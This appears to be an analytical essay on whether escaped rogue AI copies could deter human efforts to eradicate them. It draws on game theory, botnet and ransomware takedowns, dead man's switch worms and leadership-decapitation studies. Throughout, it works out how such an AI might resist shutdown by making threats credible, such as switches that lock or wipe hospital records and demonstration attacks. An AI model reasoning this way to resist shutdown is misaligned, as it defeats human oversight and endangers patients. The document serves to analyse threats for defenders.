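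Hunters who expect to face other rogue AIs have a reputation of their own to protect. Kreps and Wilson also analysed a version of their model in which each side thinks the other may be the kind that never gives in. Both may then keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will stop first.

Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked where the small chance that the chain store is determined to fight comes from. Suppose it comes from a commitment that the chain store is free to make, and that its rivals observe with a slight chance of error. Since any sign of the commitment may be mistaken, the rivals go by what a sensible chain would have committed itself to. In the last town where it might fight, the rival will enter anyway, so a sensible chain would not commit itself to fighting there, and the paradox returns in full. This suggests that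 ambiguous signs that a rogue AI has built a switch should not sway its hunters much, unless they have some other reason to think it would build one. The proof excludes commitments to act at random, however, which Adolph and Wolfstetter acknowledge can preserve the value of commitment in a related model.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat can be credible even if the person making it would never choose disaster. They can start something that might get out of hand, and stop only when the other side gives way. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other has little reason to believe it. Rocking the boat until the other rows is more persuasive, because the boat might tip over by accident.

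A rogue AI could do the same by locking hospital records in a way that has a 5 per cent chance each day of permanently destroying them. If the hunters can finish the takedown in four days and then restore the records, the total risk is about 19 per cent and they should continue. If they need five days, the risk is about 23 per cent, which is above their threshold. Whether such a threat works can therefore depend on the speed of the takedown.

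If the hunters ignore such a threat and suffer no harm, that does not show it was a bluff. As Schelling puts it, someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the next will be safer. But the risk has to be real, which is a drawback for the agent. If the records are ruined on the second day, the hunters have already suffered the worst and the agent has nothing left to bargain with.

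### Revenge and policies chosen in advance

An agent that wants revenge for its own sake doesn't need a switch or a reputation to make its threat credible. People often behave a little like this. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Many people reject an unfair share even though it costs them money. Clifton suggests that AI systems might pick up similar habits by imitating people or by training alongside other agents.

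Clifton also points out that AIs lack the signals, such as visible anger, that people evolved to show their intentions. An agent could therefore be vengeful but unable to convince anyone of it. That would be bad for both sides, because its threats would not deter the hunters and it would retaliate anyway.

Some decision theories lead to a similar result without any emotion. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, even when a particular step would now leave it worse off. Suppose our cornered agent expects 10 if the hunters leave it alone for good, 1 if they remove it peacefully, and −1 if they remove it and it retaliates. If s is the chance that a policy of retaliating makes the hunters back down, the policy is worth 10s − (1−s). This is more than the 1 from peaceful removal if s is above about 18 per cent. An agent that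 adopted the policy for this reason would retaliate even after the threat had failed.

The same reasoning gives the hunters a defence. If the agent knows that they will go ahead whatever it threatens, s is zero and the policy is worth −1, so the agent does better not to adopt it. Each side therefore gains by fixing its policy first and making sure the other knows. Clifton discusses the danger of such "commitment races", in which both sides commit before either learns what the other has done. If that happened here, the hunters would eradicate the AI and the hospitals would lose their records.

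It is unclear whether any existing agent makes decisions this way. A language model can explain updateless decision theory, but that is weak evidence that it would act on the theory when doing so would leave it worse off.

### Commitments written in code

Computer programs might be able to show an opponent the exact rule they will follow, which people cannot do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes his solution to the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise betrays. If each player loses 1 when both cooperate and 2 when both betray,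 neither gains by switching to a program that betrays, because the programs would no longer match and the other would betray too. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

The method would work for threats too. If a program would wipe the records after a takedown and otherwise leave them alone, the threat would be credible to anyone who could read the code. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. These outcomes include very lopsided bargains as well as fair ones, so being able to read each other's code does not by itself protect anyone from extortion.

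The theory still has gaps. Requiring an exact copy is fragile, since one extra space in the code breaks the match. Oesterheld proposed a more robust program that simulates its opponent. *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* (2025) shows that programs relying on simulation cannot achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows unless they share a source of random numbers. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell found several counterintuitive results for agents that can read each other's code, so even full transparency may not make the outcome obvious.

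A fugitive agent would also have practical trouble using readable code to make a threat credible. Its behaviour comes largely from trained weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules. It could also show the hunters one program while running another. In Clifton's example, two robots play the prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons, and reading a robot's code does not prove that the code controls its finger. And if the hunters can inspect the program that would wipe the records, they have a good chance of disabling it. Readable commitments seem more likely to help AI agents cooperate with each other than to help them frighten people.

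### The price of announcing a threat

To deter anyone, the agent has to reveal how it would retaliate. Schelling observed that the evidence proving someone can carry out a threat may also help the other side defeat it.

Announcing a threat is especially risky for a well-hidden copy, such as the one in the earlier example whose future was worth 8.5. If the threat works, the hunters leave the copy alone and its future is worth 10. If it fails, exposure cuts that value to 1.8, as before. The copy should announce the threat only if the threat has more than an 82 per cent chance of working. A copy that the hunters have already found has no secrecy to lose, so most threats should come from such copies.

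A discovered copy loses almost nothing by bluffing. Suppose that one discovered copy in ten has a working switch and says so, and that half of the rest falsely claim to have one. Then only about 18 per cent of the threats are real, and the hunters should go ahead even if they cannot disarm any switches. If they can disarm 60 per cent of real switches, the risk that a copy making the threat can carry it out falls to about 7 per cent.

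The agent could show that its threat is real by wiping one hospital's records and threatening the other five. Schelling recommends something similar, since a threatener who divides a large threat into smaller ones can use the first few to show that the rest are serious. But the defenders would also learn from the demonstration how the attack works. If that raises their chance of disarming the remaining switches from 60 to 80 per cent, the threat no longer deters them, even if they believe it.

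### Copies that leave retaliation to others

A further problem for a population of copies is that a successful threat protects all of them, but the copy that carries it out takes most of the risk. For example, 300 copies might each have a 10 per cent risk of removal per step and a future worth 5.3. If one of them attacks a hospital in response to a takedown, and the hunters become so cautious that the risk to the others halves, the others gain about 1.6 each, or nearly 490 in total. But the attack draws attention to the attacker, so its own risk rises to 50 per cent and it loses about 3.4.

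If each copy cares only about its own survival, it will leave retaliation to the others. Then none of them retaliates, and hunters who understand this can ignore the threat. Copies that share a goal don't have this problem, so a population's threats are more believable if its copies identify with their goal, as some of Hao and Ho's models did. Hunters will rarely know whether the copies they face care about their own survival or a shared goal.

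Free-riding can also leave the whole deterrent with a few copies. If three copies hold all the access to the six hospitals and the rest rely on them, the hunters need to disarm only those three.

### Whether holding back brings safety

The worked game assumes that hospitals are safe if the hunters stop. Schelling insists that this assurance matters as much as the threatened harm. "One more step and I shoot" gives somebody a reason to stop only if stopping means not getting shot.

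Let r be the chance that the hospitals suffer the same damage even if the hunters hold back. Going ahead is then worth 10 − 50x and holding back is worth −50r, so the hunters are deterred only if x exceeds r by more than 20 percentage points. A rogue AI may find it hard to keep r low. Suppose fifty copies can reach a hospital, and each has a 1-in-200 chance of attacking one during the next year even if the hunters hold back. The chance of at least one attack is then about 22 per cent, so the hunters are deterred only if going ahead would raise the total risk above 42 per cent. One copy's promise to leave the hospitals alone does not bind the other forty-nine. An accident-prone dead man's switch also raises r, since it may fire even if the hunters hold back.

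Making a credible threat is even harder for the agent once a campaign has begun. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from starting, from compellence, which makes someone act or stop. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline and a clear demand. Often the threatener has to start the punishment and continue it until the other side complies, so the harm must be something the threatener can end or undo. An agent trying to stop a campaign should therefore prefer locking records to wiping them, because it can unlock them later.

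"Stop the campaign" is also a vague demand. It might mean no longer closing accounts, ending all investigation, or restoring the access the copies have lost. Hunters who don't know what would satisfy the agent have less reason to give it anything.

The agent also needs assurance that the hunters will leave it alone if it doesn't attack. If it expects them to remove it either way, it gains nothing by sparing the hospitals. Whether an AI could trust such a promise from humans is itself a difficult question.

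### Goldstein's bargaining model

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that conflict between people and AI systems is unusually likely to turn violent. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which two sides compete for a pot of resources and fighting destroys part of it. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each side would get 40 per cent of the original pot on average by fighting. Both sides would do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40 per cent, which raises the question of why wars happen at all.

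The two sides may fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose one side puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, while the other puts that chance at 40 per cent and its own at 60. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, they expect to get 56 and 48 per cent of the original total by fighting. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so no peaceful split can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI systems, because people cannot measure the systems' abilities well, there are no earlier wars to learn from, and the two sides may interpret evidence differently. People may also be overconfident, and uncertainty makes bluffing more effective.

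The two sides may also not trust each other to keep a bargain. AI systems are likely to become stronger, so people would expect them to demand better terms later and might prefer to fight now. Human opponents limit their wars at obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory or civilians of their own, which would leave fewer boundaries at which the fighting could stop.

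Goldstein restricts the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power that could collectively compete with states, and says that much weaker systems would pose little risk to humanity. A few hundred fugitive copies are well below that level, though they could still do terrible damage to a hospital. If the hunters have a 98 per cent chance of winning and the fight would destroy 2 per cent of what is at stake, they can expect about 96 per cent from fighting, so they would offer the copies at most 4 per cent. Almost any difficulty in negotiating, or any worry about encouraging other rogue AIs, would outweigh what the hunters gain by avoiding the fight. A very destructive reprisal would leave more to bargain over, but only if the hunters believed the threat.

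The problem of information is just as serious for small agents. Hunters may not know how many copies exist or what they can reach, and the copies may not know what the hunters believe. Suppose the copies build a switch that really would trigger a reprisal, and assume that the hunters put the chance of one at 30 per cent, which would be enough to deter them. The hunters actually put it at 10 per cent, so they go ahead and the switch fires. Both sides can act rationally and still end up with this result, which neither wanted.

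The lack of shared boundaries matters less. Both sides could recognise a line between hiding from the hunters and harming patients, even though an agent has no civilians of its own that the hunters could threaten in return. It is harder to see what would make the hunters accept a limit on their own actions, since they aim to remove every copy.

Shifts in power may be the most serious obstacle to a truce. If a population doubles every week, 300 copies become 4,800 in four weeks, so the hunters would be foolish to wait unless the copies gave up the ability to spread. Goldstein observes that bargains over an off-switch are unusually difficult because agreeing to one weakens the AI. Copies that surrendered their credentials and hidden backups would also be weaker, and would have no way to make the hunters keep their word.

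## What criminal software networks did when they were taken down

For about twenty years, police forces and technology companies have been taking down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. A botnet resembles a population of rogue AI copies in that it runs on machines in many countries, can be rebuilt after losses, and does some things automatically. But people run botnets, usually for money, and many of these operators live where the investigators pursuing them cannot make arrests. Their behaviour is weak evidence about what an AI would want, but better evidence about what a scattered, hidden opponent can achieve by retaliating.

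### Storm's automatic floods

The Storm botnet appeared in January 2007 and mostly sent spam. Its machines passed instructions directly to each other, so investigators had no central server to seize. Joe Stewart of the security company SecureWorks told Dark Reading that Storm never exceeded a million machines, while Josh Corman of IBM thought it might have nine million.

In August 2007 REN-ISAC, a group that coordinates computer security for universities, warned roughly 200 member institutions that scanning their own networks could provoke an attack. Universities usually scan for infected computers when students return. If a scan reached a computer in the Storm network, other computers in the network flooded the scanner with enough traffic to disable it. These floods could last more than a day, according to InformationWeek's *Storm Botnet Puts Up Defenses And Starts Attacking Back*. In The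 Register's *Universities warned of Storm Worm attacks* (2007), Stewart argued that the response was automatic, because the traffic surged almost immediately after the scan.

Some investigators then tested this by deliberately provoking the botnet, with their internet providers' agreement. *Storm Worm's DDoS Attitude* (Danchev, 2007) quotes SecureWorks' account of the results. In one case, probing more than four of Storm's servers within ten seconds set off a flood of traffic that lasted about two hours. Because investigators could trigger such attacks reliably, there is very little doubt that the probing caused them. The evidence for this case is the strongest in this section.

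Some of Storm's attacks probably did involve a human decision. Stewart later told Dark Reading that he couldn't tell whether the reprisals were automatic or came from someone reading the botnet's logs. But Schneier reports in *The Storm Worm* that the botnet also attacked anti-spam websites and Stewart's personal site, which a rule that responds to scanning would not have targeted.

Other attacks can easily be mistaken for revenge, though. An analysis on the website of the security company Sophos describes an early flood of traffic that hit Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation. Storm's operators had apparently been attacking a rival gang of spammers, who diverted the traffic by pointing some of their own web addresses at Spamhaus. The same analysis reports that another attack, on its author's website, was real retaliation for research into spam that promoted shares.

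Danchev asked why Storm's operators would expose infected machines by making them attack, when those machines could have gone on looking normal. He answered that Storm had more machines than it needed. Exposing any one machine therefore did the operators little harm, and exposing one copy could likewise do little harm to a rogue AI whose copies share a goal.

The floods frightened people, and Corman said it was the first time he could remember researchers being afraid to investigate something. But the botnet kept shrinking. Stewart thought it was probably much smaller after Microsoft and others began working against it. Microsoft could remove the malware through ordinary Windows updates, and flooding a few researchers did nothing to prevent that. Universities could also protect a scanner by putting it on a private network that Storm's traffic couldn't reach.

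### The hospital attacks after the TrickBot disruption

TrickBot was a botnet of more than a million computers, run by a Russian-speaking group that also used ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The FBI estimated that victims of Ryuk, one of the group's ransomware programs, paid more than $61 million over 21 months in 2018 and 2019. In the autumn of 2020, US officials feared that the group would disrupt the presidential election, and two separate operations against TrickBot followed.

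US Cyber Command, part of the Defense Department, carried out the first operation, according to officials cited in KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs. Someone with inside access told the infected machines to disconnect from the group's servers and filled its database with millions of false records. In the second operation, Microsoft obtained court orders and worked with hosting companies to disable 62 of the 69 servers it had first identified, then 58 of the 59 that the group added as replacements. One hosting company acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020).

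The order of events helps determine what caused the hospital attacks. The dates below come from Microsoft, CrowdStrike's *WIZARD SPIDER Update*, The CyberWire and the US health department's 2020 briefing *TrickBot, Ryuk, and the HPH Sector*.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The group stops using Ryuk and later switches to another program, Conti |
| Mid-September | Ryuk attacks resume |
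| 21–22 September | First disruption of TrickBot |
| 27 September | Ryuk hits all 250 US facilities of one large hospital network |
| 1 October | Second disruption |
| 12 October | Microsoft announces its takedown |
| 18 October | 120 of 128 known servers are offline |
| Late October | One group attacks six US hospitals in a single day |

During the late October attacks, staff at the University of Vermont Medical Center turned away hundreds of cancer patients and tried to reconstruct chemotherapy plans from memory. The electronic records took nearly a month to restore. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported the argument that the attacks were revenge. Alex Holden, whose company Hold Security was watching the group's messages, described TrickBot's operators as "a wounded animal lashing out". He had found a list of 400 US hospitals they planned to attack, though they had previously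 chosen targets all over the world. Several hospitals said they had received no ransom note, while others received demands of $10 million or more. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future thought regional hospitals could never pay that much, and he took the demands as a sign that the attackers wanted disruption more than money.

Two weeks before the late October attacks, however, Holden had given Krebs evidence of a financial motive. Members of the group were discussing how to recover their losses from the disruption. They normally demanded about 10 per cent of a victim's annual revenue, and some now wanted to demand 100 or 150 per cent. That plan would produce eight-figure demands, so such demands don't help much in distinguishing revenge from greed. A missing ransom note is better evidence of revenge, since victims can't pay someone they can't contact. But an attack can also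 fail before it delivers a note, and hospitals in the middle of an FBI investigation had reasons to say little about ransoms.

Hospitals were already a regular source of income for the group. A health-sector security official quoted in KrebsOnSecurity (2022) said Ryuk and Conti had affected hundreds of US healthcare facilities, in 192 cities. *Ransomware Activity Targeting the Healthcare and Public Health Sector*, an October 2020 warning from CISA, the FBI and HHS, gave financial gain as the motive. According to the US Treasury's *United States and United Kingdom Sanction Members of Russia-Based Trickbot Cybercrime Gang* (2023), members gloated about how easy the hospitals were to attack and how quickly they paid. The Treasury also says the group's 2020 preparations aligned with Russian state objectives, so the approaching election may have influenced its choice of American targets.

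The dates further weaken the case for revenge. Ryuk was back in use about a week before the first disruption. The attack on the 250 facilities came five or six days after that disruption, and attackers often need longer than that to spread through a large network. The late October attacks are more consistent with revenge, because by then the takedown was public and had removed most of the group's servers.

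Leaked chat messages show that at least one manager hoped for more than money. On 26 October a manager who used the name "Target" called for attacks on US clinics, predicted panic and mentioned 428 hospitals. A reader's comment under Schneier's *A Detailed Look at the Conti Ransomware Gang* (2022) quotes the message from Krebs's reporting and adds that attackers hit the health sector no harder than usual that week. A reader's comment is a weak source for such an important claim, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Recorded Future's statement, quoted by the health department, that it had never before seen one group attack six hospitals in a day. Both could be true if the group bunched together attacks it would otherwise have spread over several weeks.

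The disruption probably affected the timing of the October attacks and the size of the demands more than the decision to attack hospitals. Revenge may well have played some part. But an attack meant to replace lost income harms patients as much as one meant to punish, and a planner has to expect it. Such attacks were likely after the first operation because the group had lost many of its infected computers but, according to Holden, still held passwords and other data stolen from more than 2.7 million systems. A rogue AI that pays for its own servers could respond to losing its income in the same way, without any desire for revenge.

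The hospital attacks did not stop the takedown. Microsoft kept returning to court for new orders, and by early November Intel 471 (2020), a company that monitors cybercrime, confirmed that the disruption of TrickBot's control servers had succeeded. The group survived by switching to a different program, BazarLoader, to get into victims' networks. US officials had not expected the first operation to dismantle TrickBot permanently.

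In early 2022, the part of the group that operated Conti publicly threatened to retaliate for any cyber warfare against the Russian-speaking world (The Intercept, 2022). The threat backfired within days, when someone broke into the server that carried Conti's private messages and published almost two years of them, according to The Record's *Inside Conti leaks*.

### ALPHV lifts its ban on hospitals

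ALPHV, also called BlackCat, was a ransomware group run like a franchise. Its administrators maintained the software and a website for publishing stolen data, while independent affiliates carried out the attacks and shared the ransoms with them. By September 2023 the group had compromised more than 1,000 organisations, according to CISA (2023), the US government's cyber-defence agency.

In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the ransomware group ALPHV and seized several of its websites. ALPHV retook its main site and, according to SC Media, posted a message telling its affiliates that it was lifting its restriction on attacking critical infrastructure because of the FBI's actions. The message specifically named hospitals and nuclear power plants. In February 2024 the FBI, CISA and HHS updated their advisory on the group, *#StopRansomware* (2023). They reported that ALPHV had leaked data from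 nearly 70 victims since mid-December and that health care was the most common sector among them. The agencies called this a likely response to the post, and they mentioned no attack on a nuclear plant.

The evidence of motive is stronger here than for TrickBot, because the administrators gave the FBI's action as their reason. It is less clear that hospitals suffered more as a result, because the advisory gives no number for health care and no comparison with the months before the seizure. If the 70 victims came from ten sectors, health care could have been the most common with only eight victims. The advisory also counts only victims whose data the group leaked, and ransomware groups mostly leak data from victims who refuse to pay. Even under the old ban, ALPHV attacked a Pennsylvania hospital network in February 2023.

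The administrators may also have had a business reason for the announcement. The FBI had just shown affiliates that working with ALPHV was risky, and affiliates could move to a competitor. The same message raised their share of each ransom to 90 per cent, which gave them a reason to stay but did nothing to punish the FBI. Permission to attack hospitals, which often pay quickly, would have been a further attraction.

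By lifting the ban, the administrators left other people to decide whether to attack a hospital, choose one and break into it. The administrators could not easily have called off the attacks if the FBI had offered them a deal. A rogue AI whose copies act independently would have the same difficulty, which the previous section described as a problem of assurance.

In February 2024 an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. The company's owner paid a ransom of about $22 million. The administrators apparently kept the affiliate's share as well as their own, and closed the group in March. The FBI had made no concessions in response to the reprisals.

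### Worms with dead man's switches

In the cases so far, retaliation depended on someone deciding to attack or on a botnet that was already running. In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud put a dead man's switch on every machine it infected. It spread through npm, a public library of code that programmers download. The worm stole programmers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which reached everyone who downloaded them.

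The worm used npm to spread and GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, to send out what it had stolen. GitLab (2025), another hosting company, found that if an infected machine lost access to both, the worm would try to destroy the user's files in a way that made recovery nearly impossible. GitLab warned that a mass takedown could therefore destroy data on thousands of machines at once. Infected machines could also use GitHub credentials stolen from one another, so cutting off a single machine's account would not necessarily trigger the destruction of its files.

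In May 2026 attackers slipped a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, into official releases of more than 170 packages. Its trigger was simpler. Infinum, a software company that had to respond to the worm, published an account of it. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* explains that the worm checked every minute for 24 hours whether a stolen GitHub credential still worked. If the owner revoked the credential in that time, the worm deleted the owner's personal files. When it infected a developer who belonged to no GitHub organisation, it also published a message saying that revoking the credential would wipe the owner's computer. This made it a better-designed deterrent than the November worm, which made no such announcement, so defenders learned of its switch only by analysing the code.

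A third version appeared in August 2026. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) reports that it spread from about ten packages to several hundred within hours, and that public lists soon named more than 440. Its switch also checked a stolen credential every minute, but the attackers could remotely change what happened when the credential stopped working. The switch might destroy data, reinfect the machine or do nothing. Marinho considers this the main problem, because defenders cannot assess the harm they risk by revoking the credential. They know that a switch exists but not the size of L in the earlier deterrence formula.

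### How the switches changed the order of clean-up

Security teams normally revoke a stolen credential as soon as they discover the theft. With these worms, revoking it could destroy the data they are trying to protect. Infinum first told all its engineers not to revoke anything or stop any suspicious program on their own machines. It then scanned every company computer from a central system, without disturbing anything that might be running. It planned to disconnect any infected machine and preserve a copy of its contents before changing credentials, but it found no infected machines.

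Marinho recommends this order for the August version:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network but leave it switched on, because its memory holds evidence.
2. Copy the evidence, including the instructions stored for the switch, without running them.
3. Remove the program that watches the credential, along with whatever would restart it.
4. Revoke the stolen credentials, starting with the one that lets the worm spread.
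5. Check what the attackers did with them.

Disconnecting the machine is safe in this case because the switch triggers only when GitHub rejects the credential, and a disconnected machine can't receive a rejection. The same step might have been dangerous with the November worm, which GitLab describes as triggering when a machine lost access to both of its channels. Responders therefore need to know what triggers a switch before they choose the first step.

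Delay is also risky. Disconnecting a machine prevents further theft from it, but the attackers can keep using the credentials they already have until someone revokes them. If defenders waited out the 24 hours, the attackers would have a whole day to spread the worm, and gaining that time is the switch's main use to them.

The company that owns an infected machine can disarm its switch by disconnecting the machine before the stolen credentials are cancelled, but GitHub and npm cannot disconnect their customers' computers. They can cancel thousands of stolen credentials in minutes, which would be the fastest way to stop the worm, but they have little power to prevent the reprisal. A hosting company that closes a rogue AI's accounts could be in the same position if the AI has set switches inside hospitals.

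GitLab, Infinum and Marinho do not report any machine wiped by one of these switches. Victims may have kept quiet, and investigators may have found the switches early enough for most people to avoid them. The May and August switches could also have gone off by accident because they did not distinguish a revoked credential from an expired one, although the 24-hour limit made such accidents less likely.

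### Takedowns that brought no clear reprisal

People remember these cases because the criminals hit back or prepared to. Other large takedowns ended more quietly:

- **Dyre.** According to the US health department, this banking malware stopped operating in November 2015, after Russian police raided a company believed to be behind it. Some of the people involved later worked on TrickBot.
- **GameOver Zeus.** In 2014 an international operation led by the FBI took over a network of between 500,000 and a million computers. Criminals released a new version within weeks, but there was no well-known reprisal.
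- **Emotet.** Police from eight countries seized this botnet's servers in January 2021 and later used them to remove the malware from infected machines. It returned in November of that year and went back to sending spam.
- **Qakbot.** In August 2023 the FBI redirected the traffic of about 700,000 infected computers and had them uninstall the malware. The people behind it carried on with other malicious software.

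LockBit, a ransomware group that a British-led operation disrupted in February 2024, is an ambiguous case of retaliation. It was back online within five days, and its leader wrote that he should attack government targets more often. But its affiliates had been attacking public bodies before the takedown, so it would be hard to show that the takedown caused any later attacks on them.

The known cases don't establish how often takedowns provoke retaliation. A list of famous cases will contain too many reprisals, because they get more news coverage than quiet takedowns. But investigators may never connect some attacks to the takedowns that provoked them. Among the known cases, rebuilding was much more common than revenge, and groups that hit back were usually rebuilding at the same time.

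### Who decided, who was hurt and what it achieved

| Case | Who decided on the harm | Who suffered or was at risk | Effect on the defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Mostly a rule set in advance | Researchers and universities | Frightened some researchers |
| TrickBot | The group's members | US hospitals | None visible |
| ALPHV | Affiliates, once administrators had lifted the ban | Mainly health care | None visible |
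| Shai-Hulud worms | A rule set in advance | Owners of infected machines | Delayed the revoking of credentials |

Retaliation did not stop a takedown in any of these cases. At most, it scared off individual researchers and made defenders change the order of their work. Storm came closest to deterring anyone because it attacked the people investigating it, who could decide to stop. TrickBot and ALPHV hurt hospitals, which had no say in what Cyber Command, Microsoft or the FBI did. Public anger about the hospitals could have put pressure on those organisations, but it could equally have made them more determined.

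The attackers also stuck to what they already knew how to do. Storm's operators flooded targets with traffic, as the botnet had done before. The TrickBot group and ALPHV's affiliates used ransomware on the kinds of network they usually broke into. The dead man's switches were a new technique, but they damaged only machines that the worm had already infected. The access an opponent already has is therefore probably a better guide to how it will retaliate than the worst attack it threatens, as the absence of any reported attack on a nuclear plant also suggests.

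Of this record, automatic reprisals apply most directly to rogue AI, since a rule that triggers retaliation works the same way whoever wrote it. The human decisions apply less well, because TrickBot's operators and ALPHV's administrators could lose every server and still expect to keep their freedom, their skills and much of their money. They therefore had reason to choose profitable reprisals. An eradication campaign would leave a rogue AI with nothing comparable.

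## How armed groups respond when their leaders are killed or captured

Unlike most botnet takedowns, campaigns against insurgents, terrorists and drug cartels often target the people in charge. Political scientists use the term "decapitation" for a government killing or capturing an organisation's leaders to weaken or end it, and they have mostly studied whether the organisation then collapses. A planner worried about retaliation also needs to know how the survivors behave in the following months, because a group can become more violent even while it is falling apart.

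### Whether the group survives

Governments choose when to go after a group's leader, and they may do so when the group is already losing or has become alarmingly strong. What happens next may then have little to do with the loss of the leader. To address this problem, *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) compares successful attempts with failed ones, because luck often determines whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, for example, a team working for the American army poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it and became only slightly ill.

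Johnston found 118 attempts on top insurgent leaders, mostly from 1975 to 2003, of which 46 succeeded. In years when an attempt succeeded, the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since only about 9 per cent of campaigns ended in an average year. A failed attempt left the outcome about the same as no attempt at all, so Johnston saw little evidence of a backlash. But these results concern who won the war, and a group that lost could still have taken revenge.

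Johnston also found that insurgents carried out about half as many attacks, or fewer, in years when they lost a leader as in years when an attempt to remove one failed, after controlling for the region and the type of attempt. Without those controls, there was no clear difference. The counts cover the whole year, including the months before the government removed the leader and any months after the war ended, so they are weak evidence about reprisals in the first few weeks after a removal.

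Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), asked how long groups last. Price followed 207 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2008 using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live with and without a treatment. In any given year, a group that had lost a leader was between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end as one that had not, depending on how long Price assumed the effect would last. Young groups were the most vulnerable. In one version of the model, losing a leader multiplies the risk of ending by

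$$e^{\,2.17-0.073t}$$

where t is the group's age in years. A new group becomes almost nine times as likely to end, and a ten-year-old group about four times. At twenty years the formula still gives about two, though Price thinks the effect may have vanished by then.

Price's explanation is that terrorist leaders are hard to replace. They depend on charisma to hold their followers. They also fear infiltration and coups, so they write little down and are reluctant to train a successor. Drug cartels are just as violent and secretive, but the money attracts a steady supply of new leaders.

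Jenna Jordan, another political scientist, has argued since 2009 that killing or capturing leaders usually fails and may even prolong the life of groups that would otherwise have dissolved. *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (Jordan, 2014) attributes some groups' survival to their bureaucracy and their support in the surrounding community. Older and larger groups tend to have clear procedures for choosing a successor. The United States launched 109 strikes on al-Qaeda's leadership between 2001 and 2011, yet attacks by the group and its affiliates rose steadily, according to a summary of Jordan's study in IMLebanon's *Decapitating terrorist groups very often backfires*. Jordan later assembled 1,276 cases of leadership targeting from 1970 to 2016. A review from NDU Press (2023) reports that Islamist groups were nearly three times as likely as others to renew their attacks within a year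 of losing a leader.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each researcher defined success. Jordan's 2009 study counted a decapitation as successful only if the group ended within two years. Only 40 of the 131 decapitated groups in Price's data ended that quickly, so decapitation usually failed by Jordan's standard, even though it made groups much more likely to end in any given year.

The researchers also studied different groups. Johnston looked at guerrilla wars and had only ten cases of Islamist insurgents losing a leader, while Jordan's work on al-Qaeda concerns the decade after 2001. This may not fully explain why their findings differ. Price found that a group's size made no difference and that religious groups were almost five times as likely as nationalist ones to end after losing a leader, whereas Jordan's book *Leadership Decapitation* (2019) lists both large groups and religious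 groups among those that withstand the loss of a leader. Price and Jordan agree that older groups are more resilient. In Johnston's data, however, removing a leader worked at least as well in wars that had lasted more than ten years as in shorter ones, though only 27 observations came from the longer wars.

### Three explanations for violence afterwards

If a group carries out twice as many attacks in the months after its leader dies, it may be taking revenge. Other possible explanations are that the leader had been holding subordinates back, or that several people are now fighting over the leader's position.

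Knowing who attacked whom helps tell these explanations apart, which a count of attacks can't do. A group that wants revenge has reason to attack the government soon and claim responsibility. Subordinates who no longer answer to anyone are more likely to choose easy targets, and whoever is nominally in charge may deny involvement. A fight over succession mostly kills members of the group and its rivals.

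The explanation matters because a government might be able to prevent further revenge by offering to stop its strikes, but nobody can accept that offer on behalf of subordinates who have stopped taking orders.

*Explaining Terrorism* (Abrahms and Potter, 2015) argues that leaders' loss of control over their members is an important and neglected cause of attacks on civilians. Leaders usually know that killing civilians reduces public support for a group. Foot soldiers have less experience of this and may gain more from violence, through loot or promotion, so leaders have to supervise and punish them. Abrahms and Potter found that militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa were more likely to attack civilians if they lacked centralised leadership. In the tribal areas along the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, groups became much less selective in their violence after drone strikes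 weakened their leadership. The paper also describes how the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group, turned to terrorism during the uprising of the early 2000s. Low-level members already had reason to attack civilians, and pressure on the group's leaders had left them free to do so.

Abrahms and Mierau (2017), in *Leadership Matters*, compared militants' targets after successful and failed strikes on their leaders, and found more attacks on civilians after the successful ones. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, points out that Abrahms and Mierau had to treat all the groups in the region as one, so a general change in the war over time could have produced the same pattern.

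### Drone strikes in Pakistan

Rigterink followed thirteen groups month by month from 2004 to 2015 and compared 15 drone strikes that killed a leader with 30 that missed. In the second, third and sixth months after a hit, groups carried out 48 to 70 per cent more attacks than after a miss, when they averaged about seven a month. The difference in the other months was too small to distinguish from chance, and misses had no detectable effect on the number of attacks.

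Rigterink then looked for evidence of each explanation. After a hit, groups were more likely to splinter and militants to fight each other. Unclaimed attacks also became more common. The increase was largest for the Taliban and al-Qaeda, which had relied most on central control. This suggests that new leaders could not restrain their members. Hiding from drones made restraint harder, since some leaders gave up phones and meetings and lost contact with their fighters for months. Rigterink found no sign that strikes killing civilians led to more attacks, which counts against public anger as the cause.

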